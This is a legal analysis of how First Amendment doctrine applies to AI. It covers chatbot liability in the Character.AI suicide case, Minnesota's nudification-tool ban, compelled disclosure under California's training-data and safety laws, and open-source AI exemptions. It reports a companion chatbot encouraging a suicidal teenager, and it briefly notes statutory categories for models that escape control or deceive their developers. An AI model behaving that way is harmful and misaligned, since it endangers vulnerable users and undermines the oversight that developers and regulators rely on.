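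Even if a court agreed that a chatbot's words were speech, its maker could still lose the parents' lawsuit, because courts have disagreed about whether people can be punished for encouraging suicide. In Minnesota, a former nurse sought out suicidal people online, posed as one of them and urged them to kill themselves. Ruling on his case in 2014, the state's highest court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide but kept the ban on assisting it. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had used calls and text messages to press her boyfriend to kill himself.

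### Whether words can be a product defect

Plaintiffs can try to avoid the speech question by claiming that a chatbot is a defective product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a product liability claim over *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* by two people who had relied on the book, eaten mushrooms they picked and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that product liability law covers physical things and not ideas. Barthold makes the same argument about chatbots, saying that because a chatbot exists to talk, a legal duty to make its conversation safe is a duty to censor.

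Chatbots differ from books in ways that help the parents, however. A chatbot's maker can test it on simulated users in distress before release, then monitor it and correct it quickly. Some of its features, such as whether it checks a user's age or lets a parent set limits, don't concern what it says. The ruling in *Lemmon v. Snap*, the speed-filter case, relied on a similar distinction.

A similar test would separate the parents' claims in the self-harm case. An age check would not change what the chatbot says, so the parents could call its absence a defect. A duty to give a crisis line's number to users who express despair would require particular words, so the company could object that a court was dictating speech. If the parents could sue only over the age check, they would have to prove that its absence caused the harm, which would be difficult because they believe the chatbot's words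 hurt their son.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The self-harm case closely resembles a real one. Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023, when he was 14. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and he became attached to one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from *Game of Thrones*. He told the character that he thought about suicide, and in one exchange it urged him not to hurt himself. In their last conversation, in February 2024, he asked what would happen if he could come home to it right now. It answered, "Please do my sweet king." He then killed himself.

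His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the app was defective and that the company had marketed it to children without adequate safeguards.

In January 2025 Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the public has a right to receive information and ideas from AI, whether or not any speaker has rights. It compared the lawsuit to earlier ones that blamed songs and games for suicides and that courts had dismissed on free-speech grounds.

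In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) would qualify. She drew on Barrett's concurrence, in which Barrett expressed doubts about whether a human being had made an expressive choice.

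Conway also allowed the product claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in it, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression inside it. The sentence that mattered most to the case, "Please do my sweet king," is hard to treat as a defect under this distinction because it is as clearly expression as anything in the app.

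Barthold calls the ruling wrong in law and logic, because such a lawsuit assumes that the chatbot's message influenced the boy. That objection works against the claim that chatbot text cannot communicate, but it is weaker against Conway's choice to put off the decision. A judge considering a motion to dismiss usually has only the complaint and the parties' arguments, and how much the developer shaped the character's replies is partly a question of fact.

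No court will answer that question in this case, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, as did several other families who had sued. They did not publish the terms. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, but lawyers still cite it. Minnesota cited it in a case about pictures seven months after the settlement.

### Minnesota's law on nudification tools

In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew and trusted had used AI to make pornographic images from ordinary photographs of them. One said he had done the same to more than 80 other women. The legislature responded by passing a ban on the tools, and only one member in either chamber voted against it.

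The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" pictures or doing it for them. It also bars anyone from advertising such a service. The law defines nudifying as producing an image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part the original did not show and is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. Software that requires substantial skill from the user is exempt, and the state says this exemption covers Photoshop.

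A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each access, download or use, and the person in the picture can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. The text does not require the company to have known about or intended the image, and it has no exception for people who consented.

xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. It called the law an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. According to TechSpot, it calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion, which assumes the maximum penalty every time. It also warned that the law could reach pictures of shirtless men or of people in swimwear. That reading is plausible because the law borrows its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sex-crimes statute, which includes the inner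 thigh, the buttocks and the breast.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that xAI had no speech of its own at stake. xAI had described Grok Imagine's output in its complaint as "images and videos that users create", and the state argued that providing a tool is conduct. It cited the Third Circuit's gun-file ruling and Conway's treatment of Character.AI as a product.

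The state also denied that xAI could defend its users' speech, because the company forbids them to make nudified images and has sued some of those who did. That argument is good when users want a nude image of a classmate, but weaker when they want a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman, one of xAI's examples, because xAI and those users want the same thing. Minnesota said that they could make the picture in Photoshop and that the ban does not cover parody that nobody would mistake for a real image.

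The state's claim that the law is content-neutral is harder to accept, since whether the law applies depends on what a picture shows. The state responded that a law is not content-based just because applying it requires some examination of speech. It also argued that the law would survive strict scrutiny anyway, because laws against sharing such images act only after the damage is done and do not prevent it at the source.

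### The delay in suing and the appeal

Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI emergency relief on July 31. His *Order* (Frank, 2026) noted that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. He denied a preliminary injunction on September 4 for the same reason. If xAI had truly feared irreparable harm, he wrote, he did not doubt that "it would have acted more quickly", according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

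Unlike the judge in the Virginia case, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, requires separate proof of irreparable harm even in speech cases. In February 2026, it had refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because state legislator Mary Franson waited 16 months to ask, Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported. Frank therefore did not have to decide whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that his opinion did not discuss that question.

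xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported. The judges may have found the constitutional claim strong, or they may have worried about the size of the penalties. xAI had already paid some of the price of waiting, since *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before Frank's September ruling.

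In August, the Justice Department filed a statement in the dispute between xAI and Minnesota over the state's nudify ban. It took no side on the injunction but argued that the law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026).

### Why some of xAI's critics also fault the law

Mike Masnick has little sympathy for Elon Musk or for nudification apps, but he thinks Minnesota's legislature drafted the law badly. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), he objects that the law could punish a company for letting someone edit a photograph of herself, even if she liked the result. Minnesota answers that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That is true, but it does not explain what harm the state prevents by forbidding her to use software instead.

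Masnick also says the legislature ignored a guide it already had, *State v. Casillas* (2020). In that case, Minnesota's highest court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld a law against sharing intimate images without consent. That law punished only people who shared an image on purpose and knew, or should have known, that the person shown had not consented. It also had exceptions, including one for matters of public interest. The 2026 law has none of these limits.

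The ACLU of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill in February but opposed the final one. It said that the First Amendment protects creating the technology, but that the people in the pictures also need a remedy, and that the final version did not strike the right balance.

The law's lack of a state-of-mind requirement may be its greatest legal weakness, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for booksellers in 1959. Minnesota can distinguish that case because the bookseller faced criminal punishment for books that other people had written, whereas Grok makes the image itself and xAI can test what it will make. The state also pointed to xAI's own figures for 2026, which included 50,000 suspended accounts and 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. Those figures show that xAI knew about the misuse in general, but they would not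 justify a $500,000 penalty against a small photo-editing company that had no such warning.

Jeff Kosseff, in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (November 4, 2026), expected the appeal to clarify what state of mind the Constitution requires before an AI company can be liable. But the Eighth Circuit could avoid that question, because Frank's ruling was about delay and harm. Legislators in other states could address much of the criticism before the court rules by adding a consent exception and a requirement that the company knew, or should have known, what its tool was doing.

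No appeals court has decided whether text or images that a model generates are speech. Conway left the question open, and Frank did not reach it. The California deepfake case raised the easiest version of the question, because the judge was protecting a person who had published a video made with AI.

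## Disclosure laws as compelled speech

Some technology laws require companies to publish information, such as the sources of their training data or the accidents their products have caused, without restricting what they build or sell. Legislators tend to see these laws as mild, but companies can challenge them as compelled speech because the First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak.

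### The Zauderer and Central Hudson tests

The Supreme Court first used the right not to speak to protect beliefs. In 1943, it sided with Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag, objecting to officials forcing people to profess a creed. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court extended the right to statements of fact. It struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their past collections had reached the charities. The Court reasoned that a speaker who must add a fact delivers a different message. For example, a fundraiser who must first say that she kept half the money will find it harder to ask for more.

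Required labels and warnings dictate what a company must say, so under *Riley* alone, all of them would risk strict scrutiny. Courts avoid that result by treating many business disclosures as commercial speech, which is subject to a more lenient test.

The most lenient test for disclosure laws comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised his services to women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him partly because the advertisement did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld that part of the discipline, calling an advertiser's interest in withholding facts "minimal".

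Suppose a state requires the makers of companion chatbots to publish how often their apps showed users a suicide hotline's number last year. To win under *Zauderer*, the state would have to satisfy five conditions:

1. The speech is commercial. A count of how a product behaved, which a parent might check before paying for it, probably qualifies.
2. The required statement is purely factual. A count is factual, but "this app endangers teenagers" is a conclusion.
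3. The statement is uncontroversial. Courts disagree about whether a scientific dispute is enough to make a statement controversial, or only a political one.
4. The requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest, such as helping parents choose.
5. The requirement is justified and not so burdensome that it discourages speech. A yearly figure on a website would pass, but a warning that filled half of every advertisement probably would not.

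The stricter test comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case about utility advertising, and is the commercial-speech version of intermediate scrutiny. It protects only speech that concerns lawful activity and does not mislead, and for that speech the state must prove that its rule works and goes no further than necessary. A sensible link between hotline counts and parents' choices would be enough under *Zauderer*, but under *Central Hudson* the state would need evidence that the counts help parents, and the company could argue that a simpler figure would do.

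Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three views of how the tests relate. Some courts apply *Zauderer* to compelled commercial speech and *Central Hudson* to restrictions on commercial speech. Others treat *Zauderer* as an exception and apply *Central Hudson* when a disclosure does not meet *Zauderer*'s conditions. A minority of judges, along with businesses that challenge these laws, would limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct deceptive advertising, which would subject most product labels to the stricter test.

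### NIFLA v. Becerra and the word "uncontroversial"

California required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to disclose that they had no medical license. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against both requirements.

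Justice Clarence Thomas held that *Zauderer* did not cover the licensed centers' notice because the notice described the state's services instead of the centers' own, and because it concerned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The unlicensed centers' notice failed even under *Zauderer*, because the state had not shown a need for it and because it would have crowded out the centers' own advertising.

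Justice Stephen Breyer, who had also dissented in *Sorrell*, warned in his *NIFLA v. Becerra* dissent that the decision would invite challenges to ordinary disclosure laws. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, answered that the Court was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

The Ninth Circuit has since ruled both ways on warnings about disputed health risks. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made shops warn customers that a phone carried in a pocket might exceed federal radiation guidelines. It acknowledged a scientific dispute about the danger but did not think the warning forced shops into "a heated political controversy". Later panels rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists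 disagreed about the risk.

The later approach protects companies from having to state a disputed claim as fact. The approach also makes it hard to require warning labels for new hazards, because the evidence about them is nearly always disputed. Experts disagree about the dangers of advanced AI at least as much as they do about acrylamide.

### Reports on risks to children and on content moderation

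California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law, required online businesses to assess whether new features that children were likely to use could expose them to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce that risk. The state could demand to see these assessments but had to keep them confidential. In August 2024, three Ninth Circuit judges kept the assessment requirement blocked. Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, held that it made businesses give opinions about harmful content and that these opinions were not commercial speech, and he applied strict scrutiny. He thought the First Amendment still applied to the assessments even though they were confidential.

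The panel sent other parts of the law back to the trial judge, who blocked the law again in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

Less than three weeks after the first of these rulings, the same three judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a case about another California law. The law required large social media companies to report to the state on how they moderated posts, including how many they flagged in each of several categories. *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the categories as hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference.

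The trial judge had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. Smith reversed, reasoning that requiring a company to explain whether and how it treats "misinformation" makes it take a position on a politically charged subject, in terms the state has chosen. He suggested that a state could require a company to publish its existing terms of service and moderation policies, because those are facts about what it offers, but he distinguished them from the company's opinions about the policies and its reasons for them.

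Requiring a company to disclose that it bans racist abuse adds little, because the company has already taken that position. But a company that has deliberately avoided defining misinformation cannot complete the required report without revealing that choice, and the official who reads the report can sue the company.

### X's lawsuit against New York

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act covers almost the same five subjects. X sued to void it, but Judge John Cronan in Manhattan dismissed the suit on August 26 (Stempel, Reuters, 2026). He rejected X's argument that the law violated the First Amendment by threatening the company with lawsuits and large fines unless it disclosed "highly sensitive and controversial speech".

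Judges in New York follow the Second Circuit and are not bound by Ninth Circuit rulings. In 2001, the Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* to labels on products containing mercury. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), it held that requiring a business to state facts about the terms of its service does not raise a controversial subject. X could appeal, and the Second Circuit would then have to decide whether a company's definition of hate speech is such a fact or, as Smith thought, an opinion.

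### What California's training-data law requires

California applied the disclosure approach to AI in Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which the governor signed in September 2024. Since January 1, 2026, anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system, free or for payment, has had to post "a high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022.

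The summary must cover twelve topics, including who supplied or owns the data, how much there is and when the developer collected it. The developer must say whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The developer must also explain how the data serves the system's intended purpose and why the developer cleaned or modified it.

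Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the statute does not say how detailed a training data summary must be. It also has no enforcement provision, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under California's unfair competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries, and OpenAI's was particularly general. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect.

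xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional claims. It argues that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, because a rival that learned where xAI gets its data could fill the gaps in its own. It also calls the law too vague, since a "high-level" summary could mean 100 words or 100 pages.

In its speech claim, xAI cites *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp.* to argue that a duty to state particular facts is a content-based rule that requires strict scrutiny. It adds that the law discriminates by viewpoint, pointing to the exemptions for systems used for security, aircraft or national defense and to a state senate analysis that discussed finding and reducing bias in AI. The company sees the law as an attempt to influence what its chatbot Grok says by putting pressure on the data Grok learns from. In case a court applies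 a more lenient test, xAI argues that customers care about how a model performs, which it already reports, and that only competitors would use the summaries.

### Judge Bernal's ruling

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal Central District of California refused to block California's AI training disclosure law with an injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the main parts of his order. He held that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they give people information about a product they might use. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He also thought customers were entitled to avoid a model if they believed its data was politically slanted.

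He rejected the claim of viewpoint discrimination. The harshest remark about biased data came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill. The statute does not mention bias or regulate what models say. In *Sorrell*, by contrast, the hostile language came from the legislature's findings.

Bernal applied *Central Hudson*, a stricter test than *Zauderer*. He said he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* except for misleading advertisements. He thought it "strains credulity" to say that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but that evidence might later show that they had little value or that the law demanded more than it needed to. xAI had therefore shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to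 Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

He also found that xAI was unlikely to win on its trade-secret or vagueness claims. The list of topics makes the disclosure duty reasonably clear, and xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

The law does not specify how much detail a summary needs, which both helps and hurts California. If a few general paragraphs are enough, compliance costs little and reveals no secrets, but the summary may be too vague to help anyone choose a product, as *Central Hudson* requires. If the state demands enough detail to be useful, xAI's complaints about secrecy and burden become stronger. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an illustrator trying to learn whether Grok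 trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a range of dates to check, but the law does not require a searchable list of works.

### The appeal

xAI appealed, and in April it also sued Colorado over that state's AI law, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes. In the California appeal it argued that commercial speech is only speech that proposes a transaction. It said it had no economic reason to publish its data sources, and that the items about "intended purpose" call for more than facts. It also tried to confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertising.

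California replied in July that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an AI safety nonprofit, filed the most detailed outside answer to xAI's arguments, with 28 scholars and civil society groups. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It points out that tobacco sellers also have no economic reason to warn of health risks, and that warnings are required because companies would rather not give them.

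LASST also notes that the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2019 that *Zauderer* applies even when a rule is not aimed at deception. This is LASST's best legal point, because Bernal had to follow Ninth Circuit precedent and chose *Central Hudson* largely because *Zauderer* involved misleading advertising.

xAI and LASST disagree about a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on drug prices, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*. Oregon makes drug companies report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes whatever is not a trade secret. Judge Koh (2025) treated the reports as commercial speech because they give economic facts about a product and express nothing else. xAI says the case concerns reports to the government, not public statements. LASST answers that Oregon publishes the information anyway.

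At the February hearing, xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients to support the trade-secret claim. LASST says the company cannot use that comparison for one claim and reject it for another. xAI could reply that an ingredient may be valuable to a rival chef and still not matter to a diner. But people worried about privacy or unpaid artists may care where a model's data came from even if its answers are excellent.

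The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a free-speech organization, took California's side. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should be more lenient toward laws that give people accurate product information, because they need it "as both consumers and citizens". *Virginia Pharmacy* relied on the same public interest in accurate information.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) gives a public-safety reason for disclosure. It says that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against AI systems that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed that data unless they know what the developer trained on. High-level summaries, however, might not show whether the data was removed.

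xAI has a practical weakness too, because it posted a limited summary of its own as a precaution. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) says this caused the company no apparent harm. xAI answers that California might find the summary inadequate and demand more.

At argument on November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had published no ruling as of November 28, according to Popular AI. The court's reasoning could matter more than the result, because even a ruling for California would make it easier to challenge other disclosure laws if it applied *Central Hudson*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists AI safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois among those at risk. It quotes a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backs California, as saying xAI's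 chance of winning was "probably pretty low".

### The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling

Nine days before the argument, another Ninth Circuit panel decided a case about California's climate disclosure laws. Senate Bill 253 (SB 253) requires companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions in three groups. Scope 1 covers what a company emits itself, Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers indirect emissions from its suppliers and customers. A companion law, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

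Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged both laws. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, a divided panel reached a different result for each kind of report, as WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains:

| Required report | Kind of speech | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own emissions and purchased energy (Scopes 1 and 2) | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Valid |
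| Emissions of suppliers, customers and others (Scope 3) | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Invalid |
| Future financial risk from climate change (SB 261) | Noncommercial | Strict scrutiny | Invalid |

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen compared a company's own emissions figures to product warnings for investors. A company that reports them does not have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. California also had evidence from studies that linked this kind of reporting to emission cuts of 7% to 8%.

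Scope 3 figures depend on other companies' data, so a company would have to collect that data from suppliers or use industry averages. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the judges thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. SB 261 would make companies predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and explain how climate change should affect their strategy. The judges thought California could encourage voluntary reports instead, or reduce emissions by regulating them directly.

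California must still defend the part of SB 253 on which it won, because the trial court has to decide whether the law can stand without the Scope 3 rule. If it cannot, the whole law may be struck down.

The ruling helps California against xAI in one respect, because training data disclosures, like disclosures of a company's own emissions, concern what the company has already done and has records of. But Nguyen did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applies, and California has no studies yet showing that data summaries change what customers do. The judges also rejected California's argument that the climate laws prevented misleading speech, because the evidence did not support it.

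### Which AI safety duties look exposed

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety information. xAI's lawsuit doesn't challenge either law, so the assessment here is inferred from rulings on other laws. A later section explains how legislators came to write the two acts this way.

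SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as the model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. The RAISE Act has a similar structure and takes effect in January 2027.

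| Duty under SB 53 | What the developer must state | Closest comparison | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious safety incidents to the state | Past events | A company's own emissions | Low |
| Publish a new model's release date, intended uses and restrictions | Facts about a product | A company's own emissions; existing terms of service | Low |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Company policy on topics the state lists | Reports on content moderation | Moderate |
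| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Forecasts | Reports on climate risk | High |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models inside the company | Unpublished forecasts | Confidential reports on risks to children | High |

Incident-reporting rules are the safest from compelled-speech challenges because the developer states what happened, as a factory does after a chemical spill. Under California's SB 53, a developer must tell the state's emergency services office about a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. Some reports may still require judgment, because SB 53 also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk.

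Risk assessments are more vulnerable to compelled-speech challenges. They require a developer to judge how likely a model is to help cause a disaster that has never happened, and scientists and politicians disagree about such risks. If the Ninth Circuit considers a forecast about climate lawsuits too subjective to be commercial speech, a company can argue that a forecast of biological attacks is too subjective as well.

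California would have good answers to a compelled-speech challenge to SB 53. SB 261 concerned outside risks to a company, whereas SB 53 concerns the danger of the company's own product, as safety warnings always have. SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods and does not require them to agree that AI is dangerous. Even if a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest.

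The state would still have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Several developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, which suggests the burden is small. A challenger could use the same fact to argue that voluntary reports are enough, as the judges in the climate case did. The state could reply that a company can withdraw a voluntary report whenever its contents become embarrassing.

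### How legislators can respond

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the state's view of a disputed issue. For biological weapons, a state could follow the first piece of advice by requiring a developer to list the tests it ran, who ran them, the results and what it changed before release, instead of requiring an estimate of risk. Each answer would describe the company's own past actions. But the state would learn nothing about dangers the developer had not tested for, and a careless developer could run easy tests and truthfully report that its model had passed.

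Connecting a disclosure to a product works well when customers are the people at risk. The victims of an AI-assisted attack might never have used the model, so a state cannot easily defend a required report on catastrophic risk as consumer information. The climate ruling offers another way to connect the report to commerce, because it counted investors as an audience for commercial information. It also accepted reducing emissions, which benefits everyone, as a substantial interest once the speech was commercial. A state might therefore argue that investors and business customers need to know about a developer's safety failures.

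Reporting to regulators instead of the public also has some support. In *Riley*, the Supreme Court said that North Carolina could publish the financial forms fundraisers filed with it, which would inform donors without interrupting the fundraisers' appeals. Oregon's drug-price law works similarly. Sokhansanj adds that SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, which weakens the kind of property claim xAI has made against AB 2013.

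The Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement that companies report on risks to children, even though only the state would have seen the reports. Confidentiality may reduce the burden on a company, but it does not change whether the company must state opinions or facts. It also reduces the benefit of the reports, because researchers and journalists cannot read and check them.

If companies' legal challenges make risk-assessment requirements too hard to defend in court, a state can regulate the danger itself, as the judges in the climate case suggested for emissions. For example, it could require particular safeguards against theft of a model's weights and defend the rule as a regulation of conduct.

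## Open source as a freedom and as an exemption

Disclosure laws require AI companies to publish facts about their models. Some developers publish the models themselves and argue that regulators should ask less of them in return. Their argument relies on the reputation of open source, a practice that programmers developed for software and that European legislators have since made a ground for exemption. It does not depend on a court accepting that model weights are speech.

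### From free software to open source

In 1983 Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a plan to write an operating system that its users would control. Companies had begun selling programs without the source code, so customers could not see what a program did or repair it. Stallman's Free Software Foundation later defined free software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. A seller may charge for free software, because "free" refers to liberty, not price.

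Stallman used copyright to protect these freedoms. Copyright law normally lets only a program's author copy or change it. His GNU General Public License lets everyone do both, provided that anyone who distributes a changed version offers it on the same terms. Other licenses, such as MIT and Apache, require little more than credit, so a company may build a closed product from the code.

In January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code of its web browser. Eric Raymond and other programmers saw a chance to persuade more companies to do the same, but thought the word "free" put executives off. They adopted the term "open source", and Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Open Source Initiative to decide which licenses qualified. Its rules protect nearly the same freedoms as free software and forbid licenses that exclude any group of users or kind of use. But Raymond promoted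 open source differently, promising companies better software because many people would find and fix its faults. Stallman objected that "open source is a development methodology; free software is a social movement."

The business version makes it easier to argue for lighter regulation. Stallman claimed a right for users against software companies, and a law requiring companies to tell users more could serve that right. Raymond argued from the benefits of openness, so a developer can add that any rule discouraging openness will deprive the public of those benefits.

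### What carries over to AI

A programmer who has a program's source code can change any line and rebuild the program. An AI model's weights are more like the finished program. Training produces them from an enormous collection of data, which developers who release weights usually keep private. Users can run and copy the model and adjust it through further training, called fine-tuning, but they can't tell from the weights which books or websites the developer used, or retrain the model from scratch. The freedoms to run and share software therefore carry over to AI much better than the freedom to study it.

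In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight parts: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), operating records and controls, applications, and human labor. A developer can open each part to a different degree, so they think legislators are wrong to call a model simply "open" or "closed". They also deny that openness is good in itself, because opening a part may serve one public aim and harm another.

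In 2023 a Stanford investigator found thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Nobel and colleagues count this among the harms of open AI, but the investigator could search the dataset only because its makers had published it. A company's private dataset might contain the same material without any outsider knowing.

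The Open Source Initiative extended its definition to AI in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must release the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release the data itself, partly because privacy or copyright law may forbid it. Critics in the free-software tradition replied that users cannot properly study a system without its training data.

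### Open-washing

In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, assessed more than 45 text and image generators on 14 features, including training data, documentation, license and means of access. Many systems that their makers called open source had open weights at best, and many developers withheld information about their training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call this open-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. They warned that the European Union's AI Act made the question of what counts as open source urgent, because developers who successfully claim the label face fewer regulatory requirements.

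Most businesses could use Meta's Llama models for free, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. In September 2024 Meta also refused to license its image-reading Llama models to people and companies based in the EU. The Open Source Initiative's rules forbid both kinds of restriction, yet Meta went on calling Llama open source.

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West raised a broader objection in *Nature* in 2024. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and West helps run the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power. They accept that outsiders can inspect, reuse and build on a truly open model. But a few companies still own the computing power, the data and the routes to customers, and openness alone does not change that. It may even help those companies. When outside programmers improve PyTorch, a free AI toolkit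 developed by Meta, Meta can use the improvements in its own products.

Since then, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have released models that startups can use instead of American ones. This partly tests the argument, because buyers now have more choice. But startups that download those models still depend on a few large developers to make new ones.

### The exemptions in the EU AI Act

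In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that imposed the same duties on large general-purpose models whether or not they were open source. A month later GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, joined Creative Commons and three other open-research groups in asking for lighter rules. They wanted the law to make clear that sharing open components in public repositories does not by itself subject people to its requirements.

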